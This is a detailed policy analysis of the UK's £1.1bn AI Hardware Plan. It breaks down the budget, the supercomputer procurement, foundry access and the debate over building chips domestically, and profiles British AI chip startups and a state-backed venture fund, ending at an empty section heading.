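Other combinations fit the figure of "over £1.1bn" less well. Leaving out the £18m for hardware security gives exactly £1.1bn, and leaving out the bank gives £968m. Adding the £400m that ministers set aside for specialised chips would bring the total to more than £1.5bn, but would count that money twice, because it is already part of the £750m.

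The plan reaches £1.1bn only if the bank invests at least £132m. Ministers promised "up to" £150m from the bank, subject to due diligence and legal negotiations.

### What the total contains and leaves out

The £400m for chips was easy to count twice because Keir Starmer announced it on 8 June and Kendall announced the whole package later that day. Reuters correctly described it as part of the supercomputer's budget, but City AM's *Liz Kendall hails ‘Brit-maxxing’ as Labour bets £1.1bn on AI chip race* listed it beside the £750m, as though it were extra.

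DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026), a notice to possible hosts for the machine, divides the £750m in more detail. It allocates £150m to the advance market commitment to buy novel inference chips and £250m to a later purchase of specialised hardware. The remaining £350m, 31% of the whole plan, has to cover equipment from established suppliers, the data centre and its infrastructure, and little of it is likely to reach a new chip company. Running costs and a quantum computing module may come on top of the £750m.

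The £120m for innovation includes at least £20m to expand the Scaling Inference Lab, which leaves up to £100m for grants to companies. The £80m for skills consists of £48m for a programme of bursaries, school outreach and teaching fellowships, £12m for a doctoral training centre in chip design, and £20m for PhD students in related fields.

The same documents mention three other sums, totalling £1.3bn, that are not part of the £1.1bn. DSIT expects the £500m Sovereign AI Fund to invest in hardware companies, among others. ARIA had already committed £50m to the Scaling Inference Lab's area of research. The UK government described the £750m for a supercomputer in Edinburgh as "in addition to" the plan.

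The plan's supercomputer can be confused with a separate one in Edinburgh because the two have the same price. RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026) placed the plan's machine in Edinburgh, although DSIT hadn't yet chosen a site. The Edinburgh computer will replace the existing ARCHER2 and is mainly for high-precision simulation, such as climate modelling. In *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, Salmon (2026) recalls long arguments between the Labour government and its Conservative predecessor over whether anyone had allocated the money for the Edinburgh computer.

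DSIT also promised help without saying how much it would be worth. UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, can support loans to hardware companies that want to expand abroad. A multi-billion-pound programme for buying cloud computing is meant to give them another way to sell to the public sector. Either could eventually be worth more to a company than a grant, but neither adds to the £1.1bn.

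### New money and old

Some of the £1,118m was not new in June. Ministers described £45m of the £80m for skills as new support. The doctoral centre and the PhD funding account for £32m of that £45m, so the other £13m must have gone into enlarging the bursary programme, which would already have had £35m. Without this older money, the plan would have totalled £1,083m, too little for ministers to call it "over £1.1 billion".

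The advance order for chips was mostly old as well. Ministers had offered £100m in November 2025, and the plan added £50m.

Whether the £750m was new matters far more. Ministers had been promising money for the same purpose for a year when the launch press release called it "new". According to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*, Starmer committed an extra £1bn in June 2025 to increase Britain's AI computing power twentyfold. In an answer to Parliament that October, Narayan said the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, had committed over £1bn to expanding the AI Research Resource, or AIRR (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

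DSIT has not said explicitly which budget will pay for the new machine, but the evidence points to the £1bn. In its notice to possible hosts, DSIT wrote that it would "continue the AIRR expansion programme" by investing the £750m, which suggests that the £750m is not separate funding.

The other purchases for the AIRR are also consistent with a machine of about this price. The department plans to rent cloud computing for an estimated £250m including VAT, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. A related notice there describes cloud computing as part of the same twentyfold expansion. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) reports that DSIT and UKRI have also paid £36m for Zenith, a new AIRR machine in Cambridge. The supercomputer, the cloud contract and Zenith add up to £1,036m, which closely matches "over £1 billion".

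The timing also fits, because the UK government expected in its July 2025 Compute Roadmap that yearly investment in the AIRR would pass £300m in 2029, and the new supercomputer should reach full service in the 2029–30 financial year.

If the £750m comes from the earlier promise, ministers had already announced £785m of the plan's money, or 70%, and the remaining £333m was new. If it doesn't, the £100m for chips is the only previously announced money in the supercomputer, and £983m of the plan's money was new. The £333m figure is much more likely.

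Even so, in June DSIT set aside £400m for specialised chips, more than half the cost of the machine. A year earlier, ministers had reserved only an unspecified part of the AIRR for novel chips. A startup looking for a customer would care more about this commitment than about which year's budget the money came from.

### Why "public and private investment" is a loose description

All five sums in the total come from public bodies. Government budgets supply £968m, and the state-owned British Business Bank supplies the rest. The private part is presumably the venture fund, because Playground Global, the Californian firm that will run it, is supposed to attract other investors. But DSIT gave no figure for their money, and the five sums reach £1,118m without it. Elsewhere in the plan, DSIT more accurately calls the same total "targeted support".

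The word "investment" also covers very different payments, so not all of the £1.1bn is a subsidy to the chip industry. Most of the government's £750m will buy a computer that it will own, but it won't get grants and bursaries back. The bank is buying a share of a fund and may make a profit or a loss.

Private companies made large pledges in the same week. Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer, lists up to £2bn over five years from AMD and about £1.7bn from the cloud company Nebius. Hazell suggests that such pledges "may be the bigger signal". DSIT counted none of them in the £1.1bn.

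### Fabrication, design, research and startups

DSIT divides the money into £750m for procurement, £150m for investment, £138m for innovation and £80m for skills. Most of it doesn't fit under fabrication, design, research or startups, the categories some people use to describe what the plan supports.

| Purpose | Sum | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No stated sum | A network of foundries, with no budget of its own |
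| Chip design | Up to £100m | Grants to companies for new hardware |
| Research and testing | At least £38m | Hardware security (£18m) and the Scaling Inference Lab (£20m) |
| Startups | Up to £150m | The bank's commitment to the venture fund |
| Training | £80m | Bursaries, school outreach and doctoral students |
| Public supercomputer | £750m | Specialised chips (£400m), established hardware and the data centre (£350m) |

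Some of these choices are debatable. The grants could count as research, since DSIT wants them to support joint projects between companies and universities as well as prototypes. A company that has a prototype made will also pay part of its grant to a foundry, so some of the money will go to fabrication, though probably abroad. The doctoral centre trains designers by having them do research, so it could go under any of three headings.

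The £400m for chips is the hardest to categorise because it buys equipment for a public computer, but DSIT is spending it to give chip companies their first large customer. The table groups it with the supercomputer because DSIT didn't require the suppliers to be startups, or even British. Raconteur instead added it to the £120m for innovation and reported that the government would spend £520m on buying or developing advanced chips. This is a reasonable description, although at least £20m of the £520m is for a test laboratory.

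Fabrication, design, research and startups receive £288m, about 26% of the plan, if the £400m advance order is left out, and £688m, or 62%, if it is included. In December three British startups won contracts worth £146.8m from the advance order. Counting those contracts but not the undecided £250m gives £435m, or 39%.

The supercomputer could be worth buying even if British chip companies gain little from it. Salmon reports that the consultancy London Economics, in an evaluation for the government, judged the first stage of the AIRR a success and found early signs that demand was nearing its capacity. That stage cost £250m, a third of the price of the new machine. A companion report estimated a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on AI computing. The department that pays for the computers published both documents, and the £6 is a central estimate for AI computing in general, so it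 doesn't show whether this machine is good value. Most of the benefits would go to the computer's users, mainly researchers, and the plan's critics and supporters often leave out these benefits when they discuss it as industrial policy.

### Develop, demonstrate, deploy and scale

DSIT arranged the payments in stages that could take a company from an idea to an international business. Each stage is meant to remove a risk that would deter those funding the next one.

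In the first step, "develop", engineers with an idea for a more efficient inference chip could apply to the AI Hardware Innovation Programme for a grant to test the idea and build a prototype. The programme has up to £100m for these grants. The £18m for hardware security also funds this step, for companies working on, for example, chips that protect their memory from attack.

The engineers would then have to "demonstrate" the prototype. A chip that performs well alone may do badly in a full system, where it must exchange data with other hardware and run software that people use. At the Scaling Inference Lab, which has at least £20m of the plan's money, the company could measure the chip's performance on real AI workloads and show the results to investors and large customers. The plan also gives the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult, which will shift its focus to AI hardware, a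 role at this stage.

In the third step, "deploy", the government becomes a customer. The whole £750m falls under this step, including the £400m that makers of specialised chips can compete for. A working installation in a national supercomputer would give a chipmaker some revenue and an example to show private buyers, who usually don't want to be the first to depend on an unfamiliar chip.

Finally, to "scale", the company needs enough capital to hire more people, finance production and sell abroad. The £150m for the venture fund is meant for this step. The Sovereign AI Fund and UK Export Finance would also help, with money from outside the £1.1bn.

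By this count, the plan spends £118m on development, £20m on demonstration, £750m on deployment and £150m on scaling. The £80m for skills supports every step. The split between development and demonstration is approximate, because the innovation grants can fund a company's work up to a tested prototype. Demonstration gets the least, which makes sense because testing a few machines costs far less than buying many.

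The payments didn't follow the sequence of steps in the plan. DSIT intended to award the advance order in the summer of 2026, when the innovation programme had only just been announced, so no company could use a grant from the plan to prepare for that order. The likely winners were companies such as Fractile that had already funded development privately. A company that starts with one of the new grants has a better chance of competing for the later £250m, because DSIT doesn't expect to install that hardware until 2029–30.

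Investors are also likely to provide money earlier than the sequence shows. A startup with a government order still has to finish its chip and have it made before it can deliver, so it needs capital to "deploy" as well as to "scale". Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel who is now a partner at Playground, said in June that the firm would help "early-stage UK companies", which suggests it would invest nearer the start of the sequence than the end.

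The route is weakest at manufacturing. After testing a prototype, a company has to get a foundry to produce its chip in quantity before it can deliver an order. DSIT promised introductions through the foundry network, but the company will have to pay for production with its own funds, investors' money or whatever the government pays in advance.

### How the industry responded

Companies and industry bodies welcomed the plan, although many of those quoted in June had a part in it. Andy McLean, who runs the UK Semiconductor Centre, was pleased that the government was matching private investors' ambition. His centre is helping to design the grants and build the foundry network. Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, commented only on the skills scheme in which Arm is a partner. James Regan of Oriole Networks called the plan "exactly the kind of coordinated ambition the UK needs". His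 London company connects AI chips with light and was already working with the Scaling Inference Lab.

The more informative comments were about procurement. Oriole's Joost Verbek told Raconteur that the important change was the government becoming a customer as well as an investor. He thought the exact sum mattered less than the direction, but said Britain would need to keep investing, particularly in large-scale deployment. In ITPro's *UK's AI Hardware Plan welcomed by industry*, Steve Brierley, founder of the quantum computing company Riverlane, also praised the idea of the government as a "smart buyer". He wanted ministers to plan for AI, quantum and conventional supercomputing together, which would suit his company.

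Hazell thought the announcements together looked for the first time like a long-term plan "rather than a string of one-off bets", but thought the real test would be carrying it out by 2030. None of these people objected to spending two thirds of the money on one computer. Raconteur was more doubtful about how much of the money would reach British companies.

### The £300m "delivered" by December

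On 8 December, six months after the launch, the Cabinet Office announced that the government had "delivered" more than £300m of investment in advanced computing hardware. For most of the items with a stated price, the money had not yet been spent, although "delivered" suggests it had.

| Item | Sum | Position on 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders from OLIX, Fractile and Lumai | £146.8m | Contracts announced two days earlier |
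| Semiconductor skills programme | £48m | Commitment over several years, with some bursaries already in payment |
| Research into energy-efficient computing | £35m | Calls for funding applications |
| Expansion of the Scaling Inference Lab | £25m | Commitment, raised that day from £20m |
| Hardware security programme | £18m | Commitment, with an organisation named to run a new laboratory |
| AIRR Foundry, a test supercomputer in Durham | £9.8m | Commitment announced that day |
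| Total public money | £282.6m | |
| Cloud credits from Amazon Web Services | up to £25m | Private offer of free computing |

The table omits a £3m schools programme, because the £48m for skills already includes school outreach. It also omits the £750m for the supercomputer, which ministers said they were "advancing".

The public items fall about £17m short of £300m. Amazon's credits would bring the total to £308m, but they are the company's own services, offered to chip designers. The government's investments in hardware companies could also make up the difference, but the Cabinet Office mentioned Fractile, OLIX, Callosum and Tendrils without giving amounts. At least some of that money came from the Sovereign AI Fund, which was outside the £1.1bn in June, so including it would overstate progress on the plan.

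Ministers presented the laboratory expansion, the Durham machine and the new security laboratory as "further measures", and may not have counted them among six months of achievements. Without all the money for those three items, the public total falls to £230m, and the investments in companies would have to supply at least £70m, or £45m if Amazon's credits count.

The chip orders are the most firmly committed part of the plan. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had contracts for almost all of the £150m it had set aside, equal to 13% of the whole plan. But a signed contract does not mean the money has been paid. The hardware must still meet the agreed specification, and the first part of the supercomputer is not due to start work until early 2028. The companies may receive some money before then, but the government almost certainly does not have the finished machines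 yet.

The bursaries are the clearest case of money reaching people. The Cabinet Office counted 700 undergraduates, but that total is the 300 places DSIT had funded for 2025–26 plus the 400 it planned for 2026–27, so the government was already supporting 300 of those students before it published the plan.

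## Fabrication and the question of building chips in Britain

None of the £300m that ministers counted in December was for a chip factory, and DSIT had never planned one. Kendall wrote in the plan's foreword that Britain would "not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains". DSIT offered to help companies use existing factories, most of them abroad. It promised that the UK Semiconductor Centre would assemble a network of foundries, and that companies would get easier access to design software and prototyping. It also promised to refocus a publicly backed engineering centre, now called the Semiconductor Catapult, on AI hardware. The plan does not give a sum for any of these promises.

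DSIT reasoned that British laboratories can make a few prototypes, but the country has little capacity for the larger trial batches that come before full production. Small companies also struggle to get access to leading-edge fabs, which have much bigger customers to serve.

### What a startup would get from the network

DSIT didn't set out the network's terms, but earlier British schemes suggest what it would have to provide. Suppose a dozen engineers have an architecture for an inference chip and want someone to make it.

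They first need design software and a foundry's process design kit. The Council for Science and Technology's *Building a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry in the UK* (2025) urged ministers to negotiate for these "as a nation". To cut costs for small companies, it also proposed a national agreement with Imec, a Belgian research centre with privileged access to a TSMC programme for universities. The ChipStart incubator had already tried something similar. One of its first companies, the Imperial College spin-out MintNeuro, received software licences and prototype runs at TSMC free of charge, according to UKTIN's *ChipStart UK Semiconductor Incubator*. Applicants to ChipStart's second round had to have raised less than £1m privately.

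The engineers would then book a place on a shared wafer and send in their design by a fixed date. CORNERSTONE, a service for chips that carry light through silicon, had launched 30 shared batches for 238 designs when it sought money for its latest expansion, according to the University of Southampton. At about eight designs per batch, each customer would pay about an eighth of the cost of the masks if they split it evenly. The engineers would get back a small number of chips, enough to test but not to sell.

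Those chips need to be packaged and tested with other hardware, which the Catapult's laboratories could do. If the engineers find a fault, they correct the design and join another run.

The last step is production, which requires the company to have its own masks and a place in the factory's schedule. The network could introduce it to a foundry and might get better terms by bargaining for several companies at once. A well-funded company like Fractile can pay for its own prototypes, so it would gain most from guaranteed production capacity, while a very young startup would gain more from the cheap software and shared wafers.

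Ministers have put small sums into the earliest steps through other schemes. The pilot Chip Design Enablement Programme started with up to £5m, according to techUK's *UK Semiconductor Centre announced as part of strong support for semiconductors*. The University of Southampton's *Southampton to help expand uk chip design capabilities* (2026) describes a £3m, three-year training programme with access to Arm's designs and tools.

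### What has happened since June

The UK Semiconductor Centre is small for the job it has been given. The government pledged it up to £19m over four to five years, enough for about 20 people, as a Catapult director explained at a meeting covered in techUK's *Event Round-up* (2025). The full £19m is about half the Council's lowest estimate for designing one leading-edge chip, so the Centre can negotiate and make introductions but can't pay for anyone's production. It got its first chief executive only in May 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *UK Semiconductor Centre appoints first CEO* (2026), three years after Sunak's government published its strategy.

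The Centre signed its first notable agreement under the plan on 14 June, with Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make the most advanced processors. Rapidus (2026) wrote that the two would begin with "information sharing and discussions". The Centre will help eligible British organisations approach Rapidus about manufacturing and prototypes, according to Design & Reuse's *UK Semiconductor Centre and Rapidus partner to expand access*. The announcement included no prices or reserved capacity.

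Rapidus could eventually give British designers an alternative to Taiwan, but it has yet to show that it can manufacture in volume. It plans to start volume production in the second half of its 2027 financial year, between October 2027 and March 2028. The first part of the British supercomputer is due to start work in early 2028, so Rapidus will almost certainly be too late to make the chips for it.

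Andy McLean, the Centre's chief executive, has also been seeking partners in Taiwan. He told techsoda before a trade fair there that Britain could work with Taiwanese companies on system integration, which turns chips and software into complete machines. About 40% of his delegation specialised in photonics. Partnering on system integration makes commercial sense because Taiwanese companies already build many of the world's AI servers, but it would also increase Britain's reliance on the island.

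Over the summer the Compound Semiconductor Applications Catapult became the Semiconductor Catapult, with a wider remit and laboratories in Newport, Bristol and Glasgow. Semiconductor Today's *UK launches Semiconductor Catapult to strengthen sovereign capabilities in AI hardware* lists its priorities as advanced packaging, power electronics, photonics and radio chips. In its first phase it will add expertise in ordinary silicon, so that customers can check a design before spending heavily on it. In the second it will offer routes to small-volume production. The Council had complained that the old Catapult's remit didn't suit small chip companies, and the new remit should fix that. It isn't yet clear whether the Catapult's services will also be quicker and cheaper.

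Semiconductor Today's *Cardiff and Swansea universities sign MoU* reported that the two universities agreed in November to explore a pilot foundry for compound semiconductors. DSIT had already commissioned a study of an open-access compound foundry by 2023, along with silicon prototyping, advanced packaging, design tools and a coordinating body, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's *UK Semiconductor Infrastructure Initiative Feasibility Study* (2023). Three years later, Britain has the coordinating body, but the universities are still exploring the foundry.

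### What British plants make

According to techUK, about two thirds of Britain's specialist chip companies work mainly in research, design and intellectual property. But the country also has fabs, and DSIT named Vishay and Seagate as the owners of two large ones.

Vishay, an American company, owns the largest British chip plant, in Newport, which makes power chips. It paid $177m for the plant in 2024, after the government, citing national security, had ordered the Chinese-controlled company Nexperia to sell it. Seagate, also American, makes hard disk recording heads in Derry. In County Durham, Octric makes gallium arsenide chips at a plant that the Ministry of Defence bought in 2024 to protect military supplies, and Pragmatic makes flexible chips. The American company Microchip has a plant at Caldicot, in South Wales. UKRI's *£11.5m to improve semiconductor manufacturing and supply chains*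 lists Microchip among the winners of a grant to develop arrays of tiny lasers.

TechWorks' *Powering The Technologies of Tomorrow* estimates that chip jobs are more than twice as concentrated in Wales as in the UK as a whole. This helps explain why manufacturing appeals to a government that talks about reindustrialising the regions.

None of these plants makes leading-edge AI processors, but a data centre needs many other components. Electricity arrives at a high voltage, and power chips reduce it in stages to the roughly one volt a processor uses. Each stage loses some energy as heat, and chips made from gallium nitride or silicon carbide can lose less than ordinary silicon chips. Photonic chips help move data. The Council estimates that a rack of AI accelerators communicates about ten times faster than a rack of ordinary processors, and that traffic inside one cloud data centre is about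 10,000 times that of the public internet.

These are smaller markets than the one ministers have in mind. The Council expected sales of all power chips, including those for cars and factories, to reach only $50bn to $60bn in 2030, so a 5% share would be worth at most $3bn.

### The minister's remarks in July

As a junior minister under Starmer, Narayan said that AI sovereignty was not "about Britain duplicating every part of the stack", as quoted in City AM's *AI minister defends billions amid ‘phantom funding’ scrutiny*. But in late July, about a week after his promotion, he told the Financial Times that he was now "focused on AI chips being built here". He argued that hardware held most of the economic value and that the public wanted to reindustrialise.

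UnHerd (2026) reported that Narayan went on to discuss the need for chip factories, but did not quote him on the subject. According to The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026), he acknowledged that Britain's manufacturing base was limited but thought its strength in design gave it a foothold. He wanted easier visas for engineers, faster planning decisions and continued state investment. Neither account includes a promise to pay for a chip factory. "Built here" might have meant only designing chips and assembling the finished hardware in Britain.

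Narayan also could not promise one by himself. More senior ministers in his two departments control the spending, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan*.

By December the government had announced no money for a fab and no new policy on manufacturing. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had announced £146.8m of contracts, but these were for hardware. In its six-month review, the Cabinet Office used the heading "Building British" for the supercomputer and for work with "trusted international partners, including India" on more resilient supply chains. It gave no sum for the Indian partnership and named no project or company. India has been subsidising its own chip plants, so it could plausibly join the foundry network, but the Cabinet Office didn't mention this possibility.

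### Whether Britain should make its own AI chips

John Browne, who proposed the 5% market share that Kendall adopted, argues that Britain must also make chips in volume. His argument has some merit, because a country that only designs chips sends much of the revenue abroad and has nothing to sell if its manufacturer stops delivering.

The trouble is that a leading-edge fab costs $20bn. A company that spreads this over five years has to find $4bn a year before it pays for staff, electricity or materials. The government's December orders came to about $197m, or 5% of one year's cost, and they were for complete hardware, of which chip manufacture is only a part. British designers would have to grow enormously to keep such a factory busy, and foreign customers would need a reason to leave TSMC. Rapidus had capital of about 425bn yen (roughly £2bn) in June, nearly twice the value of the whole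 British plan, and was still at pilot production.

Running costs would be high too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts British industrial electricity prices at three times American levels. People in the industry told TechWorks that British manufacturers were already at a disadvantage because other governments offered larger subsidies.

The Council's case for staying fabless is much stronger on cost than on security of supply. It pointed to Nvidia as proof that a company can be very profitable without a factory, and a fabless startup needs a few hundred million dollars instead of tens of billions. But a blockade of Taiwan or a war there would leave most British designers with no product, and they would then have to compete with Nvidia and Apple for space in the remaining factories.

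Britain's AI services would suffer more slowly than its chip companies. Chips already in data centres would continue to work, so the country would first lose the ability to add or replace them. A second foundry would help only if companies had prepared designs for it in advance. Each manufacturer has its own process design kit, so moving a chip from TSMC to Rapidus would mean redoing much of the detailed design and paying for new masks. Few startups could afford to do this as a precaution, and the Rapidus agreement doesn't fund it.

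A British fab would remove only part of the risk. It would need Dutch machines to print the circuits, and most AI processors would still need high-bandwidth memory from abroad. TechWorks also found that Britain lacks depth in advanced packaging. Without more of this packaging at home, a company that made wafers in Wales might have to fly them to Asia for finishing.

The journalist Gavin Haynes, writing in UnHerd, doubts that the chip industry would come to Britain at all. He argues that once a $100bn supply chain has settled around the South China Sea, nobody will persuade every link to move to the North Atlantic. This is too strong, because TSMC has opened factories in Arizona and Japan with help from the US and Japanese governments. Parts of the supply chain do move when a government pays enough, but Britain has offered nothing comparable.

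Haynes also accuses Narayan of blurring chip design with chip building, which seems fair. The Council had complained a year earlier of the same confusion in the national debate. But Haynes doubts Britain's prospects in design too. He expects AI models to design the chips they run on before long, and thinks America and China may refuse to share those models. Narayan himself had cited Washington's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model in June, so the worry has some basis. If Haynes is right, staying fabless would not protect Britain from foreign governments, because its designers would depend on American software as much as on Taiwanese factories.

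The two sides are closer on specialised manufacturing. Haynes thinks Britain can do well as a "bespoke workshop" for advanced materials and components. The Council, though enthusiastic about design, also wanted ministers to explore investment in chip assembly and packaging. TechWorks recommends shared facilities for prototyping, packaging, testing and pilot production, and Richard Price of Pragmatic made a similar case at the techUK meeting. Another panel there suggested that one fund of £100m to £150m might achieve more than many small ones.

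That is about a tenth of the AI Hardware Plan, and similar to what Vishay paid for the Newport plant. Spending on this scale could give startups somewhere nearby to package and test their chips, and help existing plants sell more power and optical components to data centres. It wouldn't produce a British rival to TSMC or protect the country from a crisis in Taiwan. But it is the cheapest way for ministers to get more AI hardware "built here", and they have not yet given it a budget.

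## Public investment in chip startups, June to November 2026

The AI Hardware Plan sets aside no money for a chip factory, but the government has become a shareholder in companies that design AI hardware. By mid-November 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund had bought shares in Callosum, OLIX, Tendrils and Fractile, and the British Business Bank had also invested in Fractile. None of this money came from the plan's £1.1bn. The plan's own investment money, up to £150m for a venture fund run by Playground Global, had probably not reached any company yet.

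### Why chip startups struggle to raise money

A chip startup has to spend a great deal before it can sell anything. Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022 as a PhD student at Oxford's Robotics Institute, according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026), and the company plans to ship its first chips in 2027. Its investors will have paid for about five years of work before the first sale. A chip designer also gets far fewer chances to find out what customers want than a software company, which can release a rough version after a few months and change it the next week.

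DSIT identified two stages when hardware companies are especially likely to run out of money. The first is between a proof of concept and a validated product, when a company must pay for engineers and prototypes but has no working chip to show customers. The second is between early sales and volume production, when it usually has to pay its foundry in advance.

Investors also have to judge whether an unfamiliar design will work, which takes knowledge of circuits, AI models and manufacturing. Few European venture capitalists have that knowledge. Leandros Kalisperas, the British Business Bank's chief investment officer, called Playground's expertise "scarce not only in the UK, but across Europe" in the bank's *Silicon Valley deeptech VC Playground Global to launch in the UK*.

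Money has become easier to find, though. European startups in AI computing, hardware and data centres raised €1.6bn in 2024 and €4.3bn in 2025, according to Nugent (2026), *UK announces new £1.1bn bet on AI infrastructure*. The average deal grew from about €41m to €70m. Some of this money went to data centres, which are expensive but carry much less technical risk. In November 2026 Fractile raised $720m in one round, more than Graphcore raised in total as an independent company. A few British chip startups can now raise very large sums, so the funding shortage is probably worst for companies whose technology is less fashionable or harder to assess.

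### What the companies are building

Fractile is working on the memory bottleneck that leaves GPUs mostly idle while a model generates its answer. Most AI chips have memory stacks beside the processor, and data passes through connections along the processor's edge. Fractile wants to stack DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory, directly on top of the processor, which leaves room for connections across the whole surface. DRAM also holds far more than the SRAM that Cerebras and Groq first relied on, so Fractile may avoid the trouble those companies had when models became too large for their chips' memory.

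Goodwin claims that the design could make inference up to ten times faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*). In the earlier example of a 400-gigabyte model, memory speed limited one user to 40 tokens a second. To reach 400 through bandwidth alone, Fractile's memory would have to deliver 160,000 gigabytes a second, about ten times as much as eight stacks of the newest HBM. Fractile has prototypes but has not yet shown such a gain in a production chip. Heat is likely to be one difficulty, because processors run hot and DRAM loses its contents faster as it warms.

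To support the claim, Goodwin says that over 25 years chip performance has grown a millionfold and memory bandwidth only 40-fold, a 25,000-fold gap. Ma and Patterson's figures for Nvidia's GPUs imply a gap of about fivefold over ten years, or roughly 50-fold if the same trend lasted for 25. Goodwin is probably comparing different quantities, such as the arithmetic speed of a whole chip and the speed of a single memory connection. Memory bandwidth is a bottleneck on either measure, but a better memory design could gain far less than 25,000-fold.

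Fractile's design is also meant to avoid HBM, which many competing chipmakers depend on. But Fractile will still need a manufacturer for its custom DRAM at a time when all memory is expensive. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had expressed interest in buying Fractile's chips. This is some evidence that the design appeals to companies that run very large models, though Anthropic may not place an order.

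The company had raised $15m by July 2024, according to Kahn (2024) in *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*. In May 2026 it raised another $220m at a valuation of roughly $1bn, in a round led by the venture firm Accel, according to Sacra's *Fractile*. Six months later investors valued it at $7bn, though it still had no product on the market.

James Dacombe founded OLIX in 2024. It is designing a family of inference chips that each handle a different part of producing an answer. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) compares this to a production line. For example, one chip might do prefill and another decode. A chip with only one job needs no silicon for the others, but the chips have to exchange data very quickly, and the operator has to buy them in the right proportions. If prompts become much longer, some chips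 will be overloaded while others sit idle.

The Cabinet Office gave no performance figures for OLIX. The company raised $220m early in 2026 and a further "nine-figure" sum in the summer. The total, at least $320m, is about three times the Council's upper estimate of the cost of designing one leading-edge chip.

Lumai, which grew out of research at Oxford University, computes with light. Most of the arithmetic in AI models is multiplying long lists of numbers by the model's weights and adding up the results. In a typical optical processor, the brightness of a beam represents a number, and a filter multiplies that number by a weight by letting through a corresponding fraction of the light. A lens then focuses many beams onto one detector, which adds them up. Thousands of these calculations can happen at once, with very little energy lost in the light itself.

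According to DSIT, Lumai's processors are already faster and more energy-efficient than conventional silicon, but DSIT published no measurements. The processors still have to convert numbers into light and back, which takes energy, and brightness is less exact than a digital number. Light speeds up arithmetic, but arithmetic isn't what limits decode, so an optical processor of this kind should be more useful for prefill than for decode, unless Lumai has found an equally good way to supply it with data.

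Oriole Networks uses light to send data between chips. A large model has to run on many chips, which spend part of their time waiting for one another's results. In an ordinary data centre network, a switch converts incoming light into electricity, works out where the data should go, and converts it back. A fully optical network can skip those conversions. Oriole spun out of University College London in 2023 and expects wider use of its products in 2027. It is the only company here publicly testing its technology with a major chipmaker, AMD, but neither DSIT nor Nugent gives any results.

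Callosum, in London, makes software that divides AI work among different types of chip and adjusts the division as the work proceeds. Its founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, trained as neuroscientists at Cambridge and had raised $10.25m by February, according to Kahn (2026) in *Startup aiming to break Nvidia’s strangehold on AI data center workloads*. The software could help the other British companies, because a data centre is more likely to try an unusual chip if its engineers don't have to rewrite all their software first. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* claims "orders-of-magnitude improvements" in cost and performance but gives no benchmark.

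Tendrils is at the earliest stage. It had four people in Cambridge when it announced a $30m round on 10 November, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026). It wants to replace the central processor, or CPU, the general-purpose chip that runs ordinary programs. AI agents increasingly use such programs, for example to search files or test code, and this can account for up to 90.6% of the time a user waits. The memory maker Micron expects data centres to go from one CPU for every four GPUs to one CPU for every one or two GPUs.

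Today's CPUs follow lists of instructions, mostly in order. Tendrils represents a program as an "interaction net", a web of small nodes. When two nodes of the right types meet, a fixed rule replaces them with others. Each replacement affects only neighbouring nodes, so a chip could make many at once. The hard part is the compiler, the software that would turn existing programs into these nets. Many programs also have steps that depend on earlier ones, which no chip design can change. Tendrils has a programming language but no chip, benchmarks or tape-out date.

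### The fund led by Playground Global

The British Business Bank's £150m is for a venture fund. Playground, a Palo Alto firm with $1.7bn under management, would choose which companies the fund buys shares in, and the bank would be one of the outside investors. Investors in a venture fund promise money, which the manager asks for in instalments, usually over several years. The manager later sells the shares and divides the proceeds.

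Suppose the fund reaches £300m, half of it from the bank, and sells all its shares for £600m. If Playground keeps a fifth of the £300m profit, a common arrangement, the investors divide £540m and the bank gets £270m. If the shares sell for £150m, the bank gets £75m, half of what it invested. The real terms aren't public, and management fees would reduce both results.

The bank would be a "cornerstone" investor, a large one that commits early. This makes it easier for a manager to reach a first close, when the fund has enough promised money to start investing. Business Quarter's *Molten reaches £175m close with state backing* (2026) describes a recent case in which the bank promised £75m to a fund run by Molten Ventures and Molten added £100m. The fund could then open with £175m while Molten sought another £175m. If Playground's fund had the same proportions, the bank's £150m would support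 a first close of £350m and a final size of £700m.

Neither the bank nor DSIT published a target for Playground's fund or said how much private money it must attract. The omission matters because ministers justify the commitment mainly by the private investment it should bring in. If the bank supplied nearly all the money, the fund would in effect be a public fund with an American manager.

The fund may also spend less on AI chips than its inclusion in the AI Hardware Plan suggests. The bank expects the fund to focus on hardware companies and university spinouts, but the fields the bank mentions include quantum computing, robotics, life sciences and clean energy. It did not set a minimum share for AI hardware.

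Playground knows the field. Its partner Pat Gelsinger was an early backer of Fractile, according to Sacra, and the firm has invested in d-Matrix, an American maker of inference chips. That experience should help it judge designs, but a British inference startup might hesitate to show its plans to a firm that owns part of a competitor.

In June the bank was still "working with" Playground towards a commitment, which depended on due diligence (checks on the manager's record, staff and finances) and legal negotiations over matters such as fees and where the fund may invest. No close appears to have been announced by early December. Tech.eu's *British Business Bank invests £180M across AI and deeptech funds* (2026) reported in October that the bank had invested in six funds, but Playground was probably not among them, because its £150m would have left only £30m for the other five. Ministers also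 left the fund out of the £300m they called "delivered" in December, though they would have had every reason to include it. The commitment was therefore probably still unfinished six months after the launch. This isn't unusual for a new fund, but companies that needed money in 2026 had to find it elsewhere.

### The Sovereign AI Fund's investments in hardware

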